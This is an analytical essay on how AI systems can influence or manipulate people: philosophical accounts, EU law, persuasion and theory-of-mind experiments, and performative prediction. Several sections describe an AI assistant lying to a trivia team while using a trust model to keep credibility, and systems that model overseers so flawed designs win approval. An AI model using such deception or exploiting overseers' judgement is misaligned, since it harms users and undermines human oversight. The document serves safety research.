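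The remaining option is to ask what people would endorse on reflection. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and take the answers into account. Platforms could also ask afterwards whether people approve of how they have changed. But a system that changes people's preferences may also change what they approve of, so someone who has become devoted to gambling may be glad of it. Asking only beforehand is also unreliable, because people often come to value things that once didn't interest them, such as classical music or their children's hobbies. A company whose income depends on attention also has a motive to ignore users who say they want to spend less time on its platform.

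All of these baselines still require judgement. Reflection is the most relevant one, because the condition of selection refers to ends that people would not endorse. A change is most clearly benign when the person wanted it beforehand and still approves of it after learning how it came about.

### Process harm, outcome harm and the law

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways persuasion can harm people. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm is damage from what the person then believes or does. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder.

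They recommend that developers pay more attention to process, because manipulative techniques are easier to spot in advance than outcomes, which vary from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. One objection comes from the philosopher Sarah Buss, who argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and so does not deprive them of autonomy. If she is right, process harm needs some other basis, such as the mistakes that manipulation induces.

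Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned the distinction into two measurements. Propensity, a proxy for process harm, is how often a model uses manipulative techniques. Efficacy, a proxy for outcome harm, is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. Efficacy also doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because honest arguments in the same conversation may have caused the change.

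European law draws the line mainly by outcome. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques meet three conditions. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

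The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) interpret manipulation broadly. They include influence that people notice but can't resist, which puts them closer to Klenk than to the hidden-influence view. They also include manipulation that no human intended, for instance when a system learned it from training data containing many manipulative techniques. The significant-harm condition narrows the ban considerably. The guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. The ban took effect in February 2025, and about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

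Akbulut and colleagues explain that this threshold doesn't suit safety tests because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, and because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

### Six hard cases

The accounts agree about Iago but disagree about many things an AI system might plausibly do, as the table shows for a client and her money assistant, and for a user and a companion chatbot.

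| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but selected facts | Yes, if she can't easily tell that anything is missing | Yes, if her overall picture is false | No | Yes, if any facts that moved her would have done |
| A flood of accurate claims | No, if she can see what it is doing | Only if she mistakes quantity for strength | Yes, if she gives in from fatigue | Yes, if the quantity is there only to win |
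| Undeserved flattery | Yes, if its purpose is hidden | Yes | No | Yes |
| A companion that says it missed the user | No, if the user knows how it works | Yes, if the user believes it | Yes, if leaving then feels unkind | Yes |
| A beneficial default | Yes, if people don't notice its effect | No | No | Yes |
| An adviser whose preference came from a coin flip | Yes, unless it mentions the coin | Only if she takes the preference for a judgement about her | No | No, if it chooses arguments for the reasons they give her |

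A flood of claims may not be rational persuasion, even if every claim is true and relevant. El-Sayed and colleagues say that rational persuasion has to take account of what the audience can follow, and they regard arguments in unintelligible jargon as closer to manipulation. Forty sound points in a minute may be just as hard to assess as jargon.

El-Sayed and colleagues class "I missed you" as a relational statement, which encourages people to treat an AI system as a social partner. They see a risk of deception because they hold that AI systems have no emotions. Whether or not that is true, the risk exists if the program did not run between the two conversations, because it can't have missed anyone in that time. A user who understands this may still feel bad about logging off, just as the baby advertisements affected someone who understood them.

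A default can be judged manipulative without being judged harmful. Carroll and colleagues cite organ donation, where registrations rise greatly if people have to opt out instead of opting in, partly because changing a default takes effort. On Klenk's account, this is manipulative if the designers chose the default because it works and didn't care whether it showed people any reason to donate. Article 5 would not prohibit an AI system from setting such a default unless significant harm was likely.

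The coin flip raises the opposite problem, that influence can be risky without being manipulative. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to decide whether the assistant will favour fixed-rate or variable-rate mortgages. The assistant then argues for that side with sound reasons, answers objections honestly and says that a coin decided its preference. This is not manipulation under any account in the table. Yet if the assistant advises a million households, one toss could lead many of them to choose the same type of mortgage, and they would all be exposed if interest rates moved against that choice.

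The reviewer is another example. The manager knew its rule, had accurate beliefs and was under no pressure. Even on Klenk's account, the reviewer probably does not manipulate her, because she responds only to reasons and it therefore has to give her some. Yet she does no better than she would have without it. So a system can steer people towards an end they would not endorse, even if it does not manipulate them on any of these accounts.

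### Influence without intent

Strategic influence and manipulation overlap most where people's reactions shape what a system does. Examples include flattery reinforced by training on people's ratings and a companion chatbot that has learned to keep people talking. Recommenders, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see, may be another. Carroll and colleagues point out that social media companies have had to push angry content and clickbait down their rankings. This would make sense if recommenders had learned to promote such posts because they hold attention, though the way people share posts may partly explain their spread.

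Other cases are either manipulative or strategic, but not both. A language model that repeats a guilt trip from a novel may be manipulative even though it didn't select the words for the reaction they would produce. The honest negotiating agent is strategic but not manipulative. Propaganda that a government writes with a chatbot is often manipulative, but the goal is the government's, not the chatbot's.

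Noggle describes an algorithm that tests notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention longest. It may well settle on some that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether the algorithm itself manipulates people. Some could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, and others could keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. Others say that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame designers who did not take enough care. The answer affects who is to blame, but not the harm to users, such as lost sleep.

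A system can therefore be dangerous without any intent or plan, because training alone can select for behavior that influences people, and that influence can have grave consequences.

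## What learning systems can predict about people, and whether influence needs it

The money assistant's model of people could be a crude regularity, such as the link between exclamation marks and high ratings for encouragement, or a detailed picture of what a client believes and wants. If dangerous influence requires the detailed picture, developers could test for the ability to form one and perhaps prevent it. If crude regularities are enough, almost any system trained on people's reactions meets the first condition, prediction, and protection has to come from the other three. Experiments so far mostly suggest that crude regularities are enough, at least with cooperative people.

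### Habits, beliefs and plans

Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to understand behaviour in terms of mental states. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box without her seeing. A child passes by saying that Sally will look in the basket. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a child could also pass by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which involves no beliefs.

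One account divides theory of mind into three abilities. Associative theory of mind links cues to behaviour. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and wishes as the causes of what people do. Planning theory of mind uses that causal understanding during an interaction to work out what to say or do to change what the other person thinks, and therefore how they act.

With the client who is keen to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, an assistant that has only associations might have learned that people who mention a friend give high ratings to encouragement. An assistant with a causal model might infer that she expects little profit and wants to rescue her friend. It could then predict that she will lose interest if another investor steps in, even if no earlier client had been in that position. To plan with this model, it would find that it has no information on whether the friend has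 other backers, ask the client, and then choose what to tell her.

All three abilities can produce the same words in familiar situations, so a correct prediction there isn't enough to tell which of them a system has. Their outputs differ when the situation is new, or when the system has to find something out first.

### Steering people with a model of their behaviour

Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan showed in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020) how much a program can do by predicting behaviour alone. Using records of people playing simple games, they trained a neural network to predict each player's next move from earlier moves and results. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, and tested the adversary on people.

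In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary decided when each would pay out. It had to give both options the same number of payouts, yet people chose the option it was steering them towards about 70% of the time. One way to do this is to place the other option's payouts in rounds when the player is unlikely to choose it. In a second game, players pressed a key for one symbol and held back for another. The adversary arranged the order of the symbols, which alone raised players' errors by almost a quarter. In the third, players entrusted money to the adversary, which decided how much to return. One version learned to maximise its own earnings, and another learned to share the money fairly.

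*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method against teams. Twenty-five teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round the students saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that it tried to lower the team's score, so it had to lie while keeping enough trust that the team would still give it points.

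The researchers compared two ways of predicting trust. One was a psychological model in which trust depends on the number of right answers *s* and wrong answers *f*, with weights *a* and *b* for how strongly people react to each:

expected trust = (1 + *as*) / (2 + *as* + *bf*)

Suppose a wrong answer counts twice as much as a right one, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, expected trust is 9/14, or about 0.64. One more wrong answer lowers it to 9/16, or about 0.56, and the assistant then needs four right answers to regain the lost trust. An attacker with this model can estimate how much each lie will lower trust. The full model also scales the trust values so that each student's trust in the other students and the assistant adds up to one.

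The second model was a small neural network that learned from data how students divide their points, with no built-in psychological theory. The attacker used it to look five rounds ahead. When either version of the attacker lied, it backed the player with the best record so far, provided that player was wrong in that round.

Average scores fell under both attacks. The drop was statistically significant for the thirteen teams that faced the learned model (p < 0.01), but not for the twelve that faced the psychological one (p = 0.12). The students gave the assistant fewer points as it made more mistakes, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late to prevent significant harm. The students also didn't learn which teammates to trust. When the researchers replayed the games to language models and had them divide the points, the attacks lowered the models' scores too.

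The attacks always came in the later rounds, so tiredness could explain part of the fall, but it can't easily explain why the learned model did more damage than the psychological one. Trivia also suits the attacker, because its model depends on a record of who was right, and in a quiz everyone learns the answer at once. Outside a quiz, that may take years. Although the researchers chose the harmful goal, the experiment shows that a program can exploit people's trust without representing their reasons for it, and that the more accurate predictor did more harm.

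### A game that requires finding out what someone wants

MindGames is a persuasion game designed to require planning. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, four of which the target doesn't know. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, while the target initially prefers C and values both safety and fast development. The target switches to A if it learns that A will speed up development and that C will reduce safety. But if it also learns that B will speed up development and raise public trust, it chooses B. The persuader can't lie, so to win it has to reveal the first two facts and withhold the other two.

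Revealing facts at random rarely works. A persuader who made six random picks from the nine facts, with repeats allowed, would win with probability

(7/9)⁶ × [1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶] ≈ 0.22 × 0.34 ≈ 0.075

The first factor is the chance of revealing neither of the two harmful facts. The second is the chance of revealing both useful facts in that case. Making more or fewer picks lowers the chance of winning.

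In the first version of the game, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal that best fitted its values and knowledge. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuader could see the bot's knowledge and values on the screen in half the conditions and had to ask about them in the rest.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this version with 124 people and several language models. When the bot's knowledge and values were visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When they were hidden, people won 29%, and o1-preview did not do significantly better than chance, which the researchers set generously at 10%. People asked about everything the bot knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no language model did so in more than 23%.

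The 2026 study repeated the test with o3, a newer OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and found the same pattern. o3 won 65% of games with visible values and 6% with hidden ones. In the hidden games it asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts on average, while people asked 6.1 and revealed 2.5. Moore and colleagues describe o3's approach as scattershot and conclude that it had an associative theory of mind, which was enough when it was given the target's values, while people could also plan with a causal one.

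That is a reasonable reading, but other explanations also fit the scores. The researchers mention weak multi-step planning, poor memory for what the bot had said, and a bad fit between o3 and a partner that gives so little back. The human results are also puzzling. If people's main difficulty was finding out the bot's preferences, seeing them on the screen should have helped, but it didn't. Many people may have struggled to calculate which facts would change the bot's choice, which o3 did well. Individual scores ranged from losing every game to winning every game.

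### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with human targets. In their second experiment, they assigned values to the targets and offered them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often persuaders won.

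| Target | Persuader | Values hidden | Values visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

With human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when it could see the target's values. When the values were hidden, it seems to have done about as well as people. That is still much better than its failure against the bot, even though it asked fewer questions. In the second experiment, it asked fewer than one question per hidden game and still won about half of them.

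To see what had changed, the researchers checked what the bot would have chosen after each of the same conversations. In the hidden games of the second experiment, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, so people evidently responded to something else. Some volunteered their values, so the persuader didn't have to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its first choice, while people may have gone along with the persuader. In the third experiment, o3 could also change what people cared about. For example, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

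In the second experiment, 61% of the human targets chose the same proposal as the bot would have, 20% chose one that looked equally good given their values and information, and 19% chose one that was actually better for them. So o3's success there is evidence that it could influence people without planning, but not that it talked them into bad decisions.

The samples were also small. In the second experiment, the researchers discarded 182 of the 413 games because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values, and another 47 because nobody finished them. In the third, they kept 146 of 422 games. The 94% in the table comes from only 18 games.

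The people who make the most important decisions may resemble the bot more than they resemble these volunteers. An official who controls access to a dangerous system might offer no information unasked, ignore rhetoric and check each claim. Moore and colleagues predict that human persuaders might outperform o3 at persuading such reflective targets, but their experiments didn't test this.

To influence everyone else, a system may not need to know much about the individual. An argument that persuades most people will usually persuade a given person too, which is consistent with AISI's persuasion experiments, where personalising messages had only a small effect. And when a language model reproduces persuasive writing from its training data, it uses predictions the writers already made about their readers.

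### Newer models

The 2026 MindGames study tested a version of o3 from April 2025, so it doesn't show what models from late 2026 are unable to do. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested some later models on a different planning task. Each model had to give characters in a simulated building certain beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. For instance, a model could make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen by letting her see it there, sending her away and then moving it. Harder goals concerned what one character believed about another's beliefs.

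GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat a group of 40 people, although its success varied more with the setting than theirs. Both the models and the people succeeded less often at creating false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with false beliefs were about a sixth of those with true ones. Slater and colleagues find this gap reassuring, but it may simply arise because creating a false belief requires hiding something as well as showing something. Better models could overcome that added difficulty.

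These characters believed what they saw and had no hidden values to discover. The task therefore tests whether a model can work out which actions will produce a belief, something o3 could already do fairly well in MindGames. It doesn't test whether a model can first find out what a person wants.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied something closer to that missing step. It used a guessing game, with 5,060 conversations and 35 models, to test whether models could infer what a person was hiding, and AISI lists this ability among those it has demonstrated. If models can get hidden information out of people who are guarding it, o3's difficulty with a bot that answered every question truthfully seems less likely to be a lasting limit. But the game ended with the guess, and to influence the person, a model would also have to use what it had learned.

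Some things may be hard to infer from text however good the model is. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that large language models detect lies with about 79% accuracy, roughly the same as the 80% reached by much simpler statistical methods. Accuracy depended more on the source of the statements than on which of the two methods was used, ranging from 62% in offline experiments to 85% in some online studies. The words may not contain enough information to do much better. A system that can ask follow-up questions is less restricted, because it can collect more evidence.

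Other weaknesses look easier to fix. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a small model knowledge drawn from similar conversations and made it infer a person's desires before their beliefs. It outperformed GPT-5 by 22.8% at identifying beliefs in persuasive dialogues, but by only 1.2% at identifying desires. Part of that gain may come from learning the labelling rules. For example, annotators kept recording a doubt at each turn until someone addressed it, and GPT-5 might have followed a different but equally sensible rule. Still, the result suggests that developers might not need a larger system to model people's beliefs better.

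### The argument against human models

If better models of people make influence easier, one response is to build AI that doesn't model people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more effort into this approach for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. By human models they meant models of human thinking, especially of what people approve of.

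Their argument starts from the difference between what people want on reflection and how they judge whether they are getting it. Suppose engineers want an AI system to design a city's mass transit. They first test it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. If the system has a model of transit but not of engineers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a model of what engineers approve of, its designs may be partly good and partly just convincing, and the engineers can't use their own approval to tell which parts are which.

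A hypothetical example illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose 60 of every 100 transit designs a system produces are good, and engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 54 good designs and 4 bad ones, so 93% of approved designs are good. Now suppose a second system produces the same share of good designs but has learned what engineers look for, so they approve 80% of its bad ones. They still approve 54 good designs, but also 32 bad ones, so only 63% of approved designs are good.

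Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence between the system and its audit. They compare it to a pupil who studies past tests instead of the subject, so that a high score is weaker evidence of what the pupil knows. The argument also depends on the second condition, selection, because a system that could predict the engineers' verdict perfectly might still offer its best design.

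Their second argument is that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a system without that information is less likely to produce them by accident. A programming error can change how a system uses its information in ways nobody planned. If an error reverses the goal of a system that has information only about puzzles, the system will presumably be bad at puzzles. The same error in a system that accurately represents what people value could make it pursue what they most want to avoid. Other people could also try to control such a system by threatening things that matter to its goals.

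Manipulation is one of those outcomes. A good psychological model could help a system predict which mistakes its overseers will make and how they will react if it hides something. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that understands people could produce one that manipulates them.

One objection is that a system can model a kind of behaviour without being close to engaging in it. A statistical regression that helps detectives solve burglaries contains information about burglars, but a small error wouldn't make it commit burglary. It produces a probability for a detective to read, and it has no goal that a burglary would serve.

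The objection works for the regression because that program only reports. It is much weaker for a system that already acts on people and adjusts its actions to their responses. In the trivia experiment, the reward for the attacker with the learned model was the negative of the team's predicted score. Removing the minus sign would give an assistant that uses the same model of trust and the same planning method to try to raise the score, and Musaffar and colleagues suggest that trust prediction could help teams in much this way. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan likewise used one method to produce both a selfish trustee and a fair one. A program that only makes predictions would need substantial additions before it could manipulate people, but a system that chooses actions by their predicted effect on people may need only a change of sign in its reward.

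Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the proposal with Garrabrant in 2021, raised the separate problem that human oversight itself teaches a system about people. If engineers reject some designs and reward others, the system can learn what they like from those decisions, even if it started with no human model. Removing human models completely would therefore mean giving up much of the feedback that developers use to correct their systems.

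Kumar and Garrabrant accept a version of this. If engineers repeatedly reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, they gradually favour systems whose flaws they can't see. They think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges directly, because it acts only when someone carries out an audit. That seems right for a few dozen audits, but it is less convincing when people rate thousands of answers and training adjusts the system to match their ratings.

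### What remains of the proposal

Kumar and Garrabrant noted in 2019 that an AI trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in an artificial world. Developers of leading chatbots have since trained them on human text, which is full of people's beliefs, wishes and arguments. For general-purpose assistants, the proposal in its original form is therefore no longer realistic.

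Avoiding human models would make an assistant less useful, because people value an assistant largely for its ability to work out what they mean. Without a human model, the system would need someone to specify each task completely. Information about people is also hard to exclude. Even a transit problem reveals something about them, since it concerns where they want to go and how long they will wait. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge these difficulties and present their case as a reason for more research, without claiming that it settles the matter.

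The proposal is still practical for some specialised systems. Its examples of tasks that don't depend on people include proving theorems and manufacturing with atomic precision. A program that searches for proofs can train in a formal language, where another program checks each step and rejects invalid ones however they are worded. Someone still has to decide which theorems to prove and what to do with the results.

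Developers of general-purpose systems can still try to keep their audits independent. The transit engineers could leave some of their tests out of training, or measure journey times in a simulation that the system did not help build. The system would still have a model of people, but predicting what engineers like would be less useful for getting a bad design approved.

Another partial measure is to withhold information about particular people, for instance by not letting an assistant store a profile of each client. MindGames suggests that this offers limited protection. Hiding the bot's values cut o3's success from 65% to 6%, but hiding the values assigned to human targets cut it only from 66% to 51%. The smaller drop could be due to chance, and some of those people may have told o3 what they wanted without being asked.

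## Influence nobody aims at: predictions that change people

A system could come to meet the second condition, selection, in three main ways. People's reactions may be its reward, it may need someone's cooperation to finish a task, or its developers may have wanted only accurate predictions from it. Even a system built only to predict can influence people, because they act on forecasts and their actions can change what happens. If training rewards forecasts for coming true, it may favour those that make people easier to predict. This could affect an "oracle", a system that makes forecasts and does not pursue goals of its own. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal to make powerful AI safer by building it this way.

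Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting machine meant only to be accurate that ends up interfering with the world in ways nobody intended. One worry in the story is that stocks will rise because the machine predicts they will. This would be a self-fulfilling prophecy, which GreaterWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines as a prediction that becomes more likely to come true because someone makes it.

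### A forecast that can come true in three ways

The problem is much older than AI. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still be right. Suppose forecasting a 0% chance of an event leads to a real chance above 0%, and forecasting a 100% chance leads to a real chance below 100%. If the real chance changes smoothly as the forecast rises, the forecast and the real chance must be equal somewhere in between. A forecast at that point, called a fixed point, is correct even after everyone has read it.

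There may be several fixed points, though, and some may be much worse for people than others. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which so many customers withdraw their money that the bank can't pay them all. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw. If the published forecast is *p*, the real chance of a run is

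*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

This formula gives three correct forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper judges its AI by the Brier loss, a standard measure of forecasting error. The loss is (1 − *p*)² if the run happens and *p*² if it doesn't. When the forecast is correct, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). The table also includes two forecasts that are slightly wrong.

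| Published forecast | Real chance of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Among the correct forecasts, 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, although the bank will probably survive in one case and fail in the other. The 60% forecast does much worse because it leaves the outcome uncertain. But the best score comes from announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is wrong by about five points, but it frightens so many customers that a run becomes nearly certain, which lowers the expected loss by more than the error raises it.

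The problem doesn't depend on this invented formula. Forecasters normally use "proper" scoring rules, under which an honest forecast gets the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts do affect events, every strictly proper rule fails in some situations to give the best score to the only correct forecast. In their simulations of simple artificial worlds, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

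Better scoring rules solve only part of the problem. If there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a correct one as the designer likes. But these rules reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and they still favour an extreme forecast when several forecasts would be correct. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this accuracy. In a model that includes audits of the forecaster, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

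### Fitting people and changing them

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this problem into machine learning in a paper that is also called *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Machine learning theory usually assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. Write *θ* for the model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results once people respond to that model, and *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) for the model's loss on a case *z*. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

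PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that result from releasing it, but a stable model is not necessarily optimal.

For example, suppose a lender has two equally large groups of customers. Without the influence of its forecasts, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would pay late. But the lender charges people more if it expects them to pay late, and the higher charges cause more late payments. Each 10 percentage points that a group's forecast is above 50% raises its real rate by 2 points, and each 10 points below 50% lowers it by 2. Forecasts of 75% and 25% then come true exactly and have a performative risk of about 0.188, measured by the Brier loss. They are stable, because retraining on the resulting records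 would leave them unchanged. Yet forecasts of 83% and 17% have a lower risk, about 0.183, even though the real rates are then 77% and 23%. This example applies a coin-tossing example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper to loans.

The lender's gain combines two effects. If the customers had stayed as they were under the stable forecasts, the exaggerated forecasts would have fitted them worse, with a loss of about 0.194. The change in the customers then cuts the loss by 0.011. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for improving a score by fitting people as they are, and "steering" for improving it by changing them. Here, steering means that more of the first group pay late, which those customers would probably not want.

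Steering can be hard to detect from a forecaster's record. At the 90% fixed point, nine in ten such banks fail, just as the newspaper's AI predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration (its forecasts match the outcomes that follow) and still have the highest possible performative risk.

A well-known real case is the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for what options should cost. Options are contracts to buy or sell an asset later at a set price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who concluded that the model "made itself true" because traders changed their behaviour to fit it. The paper criticises researchers on performative prediction for treating it as a technical problem, and recommends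 continuing involvement by institutions over the search for an equilibrium. The bank run supports this criticism, because both 10% and 90% are equilibria and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer that the bank survives.

### Which kinds of training search for these effects

Training can find the lender's exaggerated forecasts only if it compares what happens after different models are released. Ordinary retraining doesn't do this, because developers fit each new version to data collected after the previous release, as if the data would have been the same whatever they had released. Starting from a forecast of 70% for the first group, the lender would move to 74%, then 74.8%, and approach 75%. It would never get to 83%, because the records don't show how customers would have behaved under a different forecast. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, also leaves out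 the forecast's effect on customers if each step treats the latest data as fixed.

Other methods do search for it. Developers can release several variants and keep the one that scores best, or estimate from past releases how people respond and calculate which model would do best. A contributor to the online discussion *predictors as agents* similarly argues that picking the best of many random parameter settings would favour self-fulfilling predictions, while gradient-based learning wouldn't necessarily, because it only improves predictions locally.

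A training method that ignores these effects can still cause them. Suppose the newspaper's AI covers many similar banks and resets its forecast each month to the share that had runs the month before. If it starts at 55%, its forecasts fall towards 10%, but if it starts at 65%, they climb towards 90%. Nothing in the training favoured failure, so this doesn't meet the selection condition, but the failed banks' customers are harmed just as much. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that predictions that influence events create new responsibilities for developers, deployers and regulators.

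Retraining may also never settle. If every driver avoids a road that an app forecasts to be busy and takes it when the app forecasts it to be clear, each forecast makes the opposite one true, and retraining alternates between them forever. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining settles on a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and people respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

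### A test for hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how easily a change in training could make a program start to steer its own inputs. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a program's inputs caused by the program's own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the shift would improve the program's score but training doesn't lead the program to cause it.

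One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by one point. A program that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the program to learn only from its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it stands for changing people to get a better score later.

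In a second test, the program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero. Zero would be the best prediction for both if the predictions didn't affect the numbers. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The program can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error now.

Programs trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many copies of the program learn side by side, and at regular intervals copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%. With large populations, the programs often failed both tests, although the measure of performance had not changed.

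The outer loop reveals the incentive because it compares copies after their past behaviour has affected their situation. A copy that happens to cooperate several times in a row is in a better position than one that has been defecting, so it scores higher and gets copied, even if nothing in the program looks ahead. A larger population makes it more likely that some copy will cooperate by chance, and more frequent copying gives the outer loop more opportunities to spread that behaviour.

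Even without an outer loop, a program set to count only immediate rewards can learn to act in ways that raise later ones. The researchers also tried Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with this setting. In three of five runs, the program went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection. This made cooperation look better than it was as a single move.

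Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose program learned to predict clicks. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 trials, the outer loop made predictions improve faster, but also made the users change faster and their interests drift further. The simulation shows that a change in the training method can increase these effects on users, but it can't show how strong they are on real sites, because the researchers built them in.

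The proposed fix, context swapping, moves each copy to a different environment at every step. A copy that cooperates then benefits the next copy to arrive and gains no advantage over it. Context swapping reduced failures to nearly normal levels in the two small tests, with some exceptions, but did not work well in the news simulation. This is a serious limitation because the simulation is the closest of the three to a real product.

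Companies create an outer loop of their own when they release several versions of a product and keep the one that performs best. Users might create one too, if they share conversations with one chatbot persona more than with others and later models train on what they shared. That persona could then become more common without any developer choosing it. More frequent sharing is enough, and people may share a persona more because it is useful, funny or good at getting them to share it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the general process, in which a model's outputs enter the training data of later models, as a data feedback loop.

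### When a predictor has no reason to steer

One objection to these worries is that training a predictor one step at a time does not teach it to steer towards particular outcomes. This is correct if it trains only on past records, since no forecast can change which banks failed last year. It is also correct if each update only moves the forecast towards what happened. If a bank fails after a forecast of 60%, the update raises the next forecast whether or not anyone read the first one.

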